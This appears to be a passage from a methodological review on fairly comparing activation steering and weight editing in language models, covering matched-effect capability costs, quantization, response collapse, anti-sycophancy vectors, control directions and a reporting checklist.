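To correct for unequal strength, researchers can set each method to produce the same behavioural effect, then measure how much it degrades the model's capabilities. Bhandari and Wade used this design to test whether steering does more damage in compressed models, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. They compared one steering method across versions of a model, but the design also works for comparing steering with editing.

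They began with the sentiment of replies in three models, as scored by a separate classifier. For each version of a model, they computed a new vector and tried a range of coefficients. They used the uncompressed version to set a target:

target = unsteered score + f × (most extreme score − unsteered score)

with f = 0.5, which is halfway to the largest effect. They then found the coefficient at which each version reached that target and measured

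cost of steering = accuracy without steering − accuracy at the matched coefficient

on 200 GSM8K problems.

Suppose the uncompressed model's sentiment score is 20 without steering and 80 at most, so the target is 50. The uncompressed model reaches it with a coefficient of 3 and the 4-bit version with 3.6. At those settings, steering lowers accuracy by three points in the uncompressed model, from 90% to 87%, and by four points in the 4-bit version, from 84% to 80%. Compression therefore adds one point to the loss from steering. The steered accuracies differ by seven points, but six of those come from compression alone.

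Steering lowered the uncompressed models' scores by between two and five points. The table shows how much larger the drop was after compression, in percentage points with 90% intervals. A negative figure means that the drop was smaller in the compressed model.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
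| Mistral 7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Combined | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

The combined 8-bit result rules out an extra drop of one point or more, but the 4-bit result is so uncertain that the true difference could be several points in either direction.

The subtraction matters for Mistral because compression to 4 bits alone lowered its accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1%. Steering lowered the 4-bit version's accuracy less than the uncompressed version's, but the steered 4-bit version still scored about 11 points lower. Without the subtraction, that gap would have been attributed to steering.

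Bhandari and Wade suggest that a model that has already lost so much has less left to lose, but that can't be the whole explanation. If steering lowered the uncompressed model's accuracy by at most five points, a figure of −8.0 implies that it raised the 4-bit model's accuracy by at least three. The rise may be due to chance, since the interval extends to −2.4.

Bhandari and Wade's procedure needs two changes before developers use it to compare steering with editing. First, the target must be the same absolute change for both methods. If steering could gain at most 30 points and the edit 50, setting each to half its own maximum would compare a gain of 15 with a gain of 25. Second, the procedure needs to drop its rule for large losses. Bhandari and Wade lowered the target to 40% or 30% of the largest effect if the uncompressed model lost more than ten points at the halfway mark, and excluded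 a run if even that failed. In a comparison of methods, this rule would discard the settings at which steering reduces capability most.

Yang and colleagues plot a full curve of cost against effect for each adjustable method. This is more informative than a single matched point because readers can compare two methods at any level of effect that both reach.

### Effects that cannot be matched

Some methods never reach the target. When Bhandari and Wade steered models towards shorter reasoning, they shortened it by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly began to return empty replies. That was short of even their lowest target, so they could not report the capability loss at a matched reduction. Similarly, no steering coefficient that Sun and colleagues tried on Llama 2 70B came close to their edit's refusal rate on attacks, and at the highest coefficient the rate fell to 57.7%. The two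 methods could have been matched only by weakening the edit.

Collapse can also distort the target. Bhandari and Wade recorded a length of zero when every reply failed. For three of the four models, this zero counted as the largest effect in their formula, which put the target at the edge of the collapse. Where at least 30% of replies failed near the matched coefficient, the measured accuracy loss averaged 53 points, compared with eight points where fewer than 5% failed. They corrected this by ignoring coefficients at which more than 10% of replies failed. The loss for the uncompressed models was then between 0.6 and 2.3 points, although some of these figures are rough because the nearest accuracy tests were several coefficients away.

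Errors in measuring a method's effect lead to errors in estimating its capability loss. In the invented example, raising the gain from 20 to 30 points lowers the MMLU score by four more points. If the developers misjudge the gain by five points, they misjudge the MMLU loss by about two, which is as large as the difference between the methods.

### Equal scores for different behaviour

Two interventions can also reach the same score in different ways. Luo and colleagues tested anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. Steering raised the score for correcting mistaken users in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of them, it lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model disagree with users in general. In the fourth, with Qwen3-14B, both scores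 rose, but the model got one fewer fact right when the user was wrong.

The results were different when human raters judged written replies. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had done badly on both scores, stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 points more often, with no detectable harm to users who were right. Qwen improved by less than two points. Replies were limited to 64 tokens, and nearly all of DeepSeek's and Qwen's reached that limit. An AI judge could not have replaced the raters, because its agreement with them was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required.

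### What controls add

Like Raj, Luo and colleagues used control directions to check that a vector's direction mattered. They set every control to the same KL divergence as the real vector on neutral prompts. For a small push, a vector v that causes a divergence of κ changes the behaviour score s by about

√(2κ) × (v · ∇s)/√(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest and F is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose two vectors have the same length and the same v · ∇s of 1, but vᵀFv is 1 for one and 4 for the other. With equal coefficients they change the behaviour equally, and they look equally good. With the divergence fixed at 0.1 nats, they change the score by 0.45 and 0.22, because the more disruptive vector has to run at half the coefficient.

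The 960 control directions in Qwen3-14B were of three kinds, with 320 of each. The table compares them with the real vector, whose effect on the anti-sycophancy score was 4.23.

| Control directions | Spread of cosine with the real vector | 95% had an effect below | Number above 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the activations | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
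| Real examples with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the cosine similarity. Random directions moved the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. Without this control, researchers would have attributed the whole effect to the concept of sycophancy.

The swapped-label directions are harder to interpret because a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. A vector's failure to clearly beat this control is therefore weak evidence against it. The overlap also supports the explanation for why Raj's swapped-label controls were the hardest to beat.

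Across all the controls, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. Quite different vectors can therefore produce much of the same effect at the same divergence, and some may damage arithmetic less than others. Luo and colleagues, like Raj, compared the controls on behaviour, not capability, so their results don't show which vectors damage it less. For a fine-tuned edit, a similar control would be a LoRA edit trained with swapped labels and scaled to the same divergence.

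Controls can also show that a test is too weak. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with a known alignment to the behaviour score. A preliminary version of their test detected an alignment of 0.20 but missed one of 0.15, which is about the alignment of the real vector. A failure to detect an effect therefore didn't show that there was none. Likewise, before reporting that an intervention does no harm, researchers should show that their test can detect harm, as Bhandari and Wade did by steering every token on MMLU.

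### The minimum a comparison should report

| What to report | Cause of disagreement it addresses |
|---|---|
| Effect and cost at several strengths of each method, compared at the same effect and relative to the untouched model, with any effect that one method can't reach | Unequal strength |
| Each cost separately, including a test with written solutions, the share of failed replies and a check for unwanted changes in behaviour | Different measures of cost |
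| Layers, number of settings tried, and amount and kind of data for each method | Unequal tuning effort |
| Results on questions that played no part in choosing the settings | Choosing and testing on the same data |
| The formula for each intervention and, where possible, a run of the same formula in the other location | Different operations mistaken for different locations |
| The tokens that each hook changes, in the tests and in actual use | Hooks applied to different tokens |
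| The number of questions and an interval for the difference between the methods, calculated question by question | Small samples |
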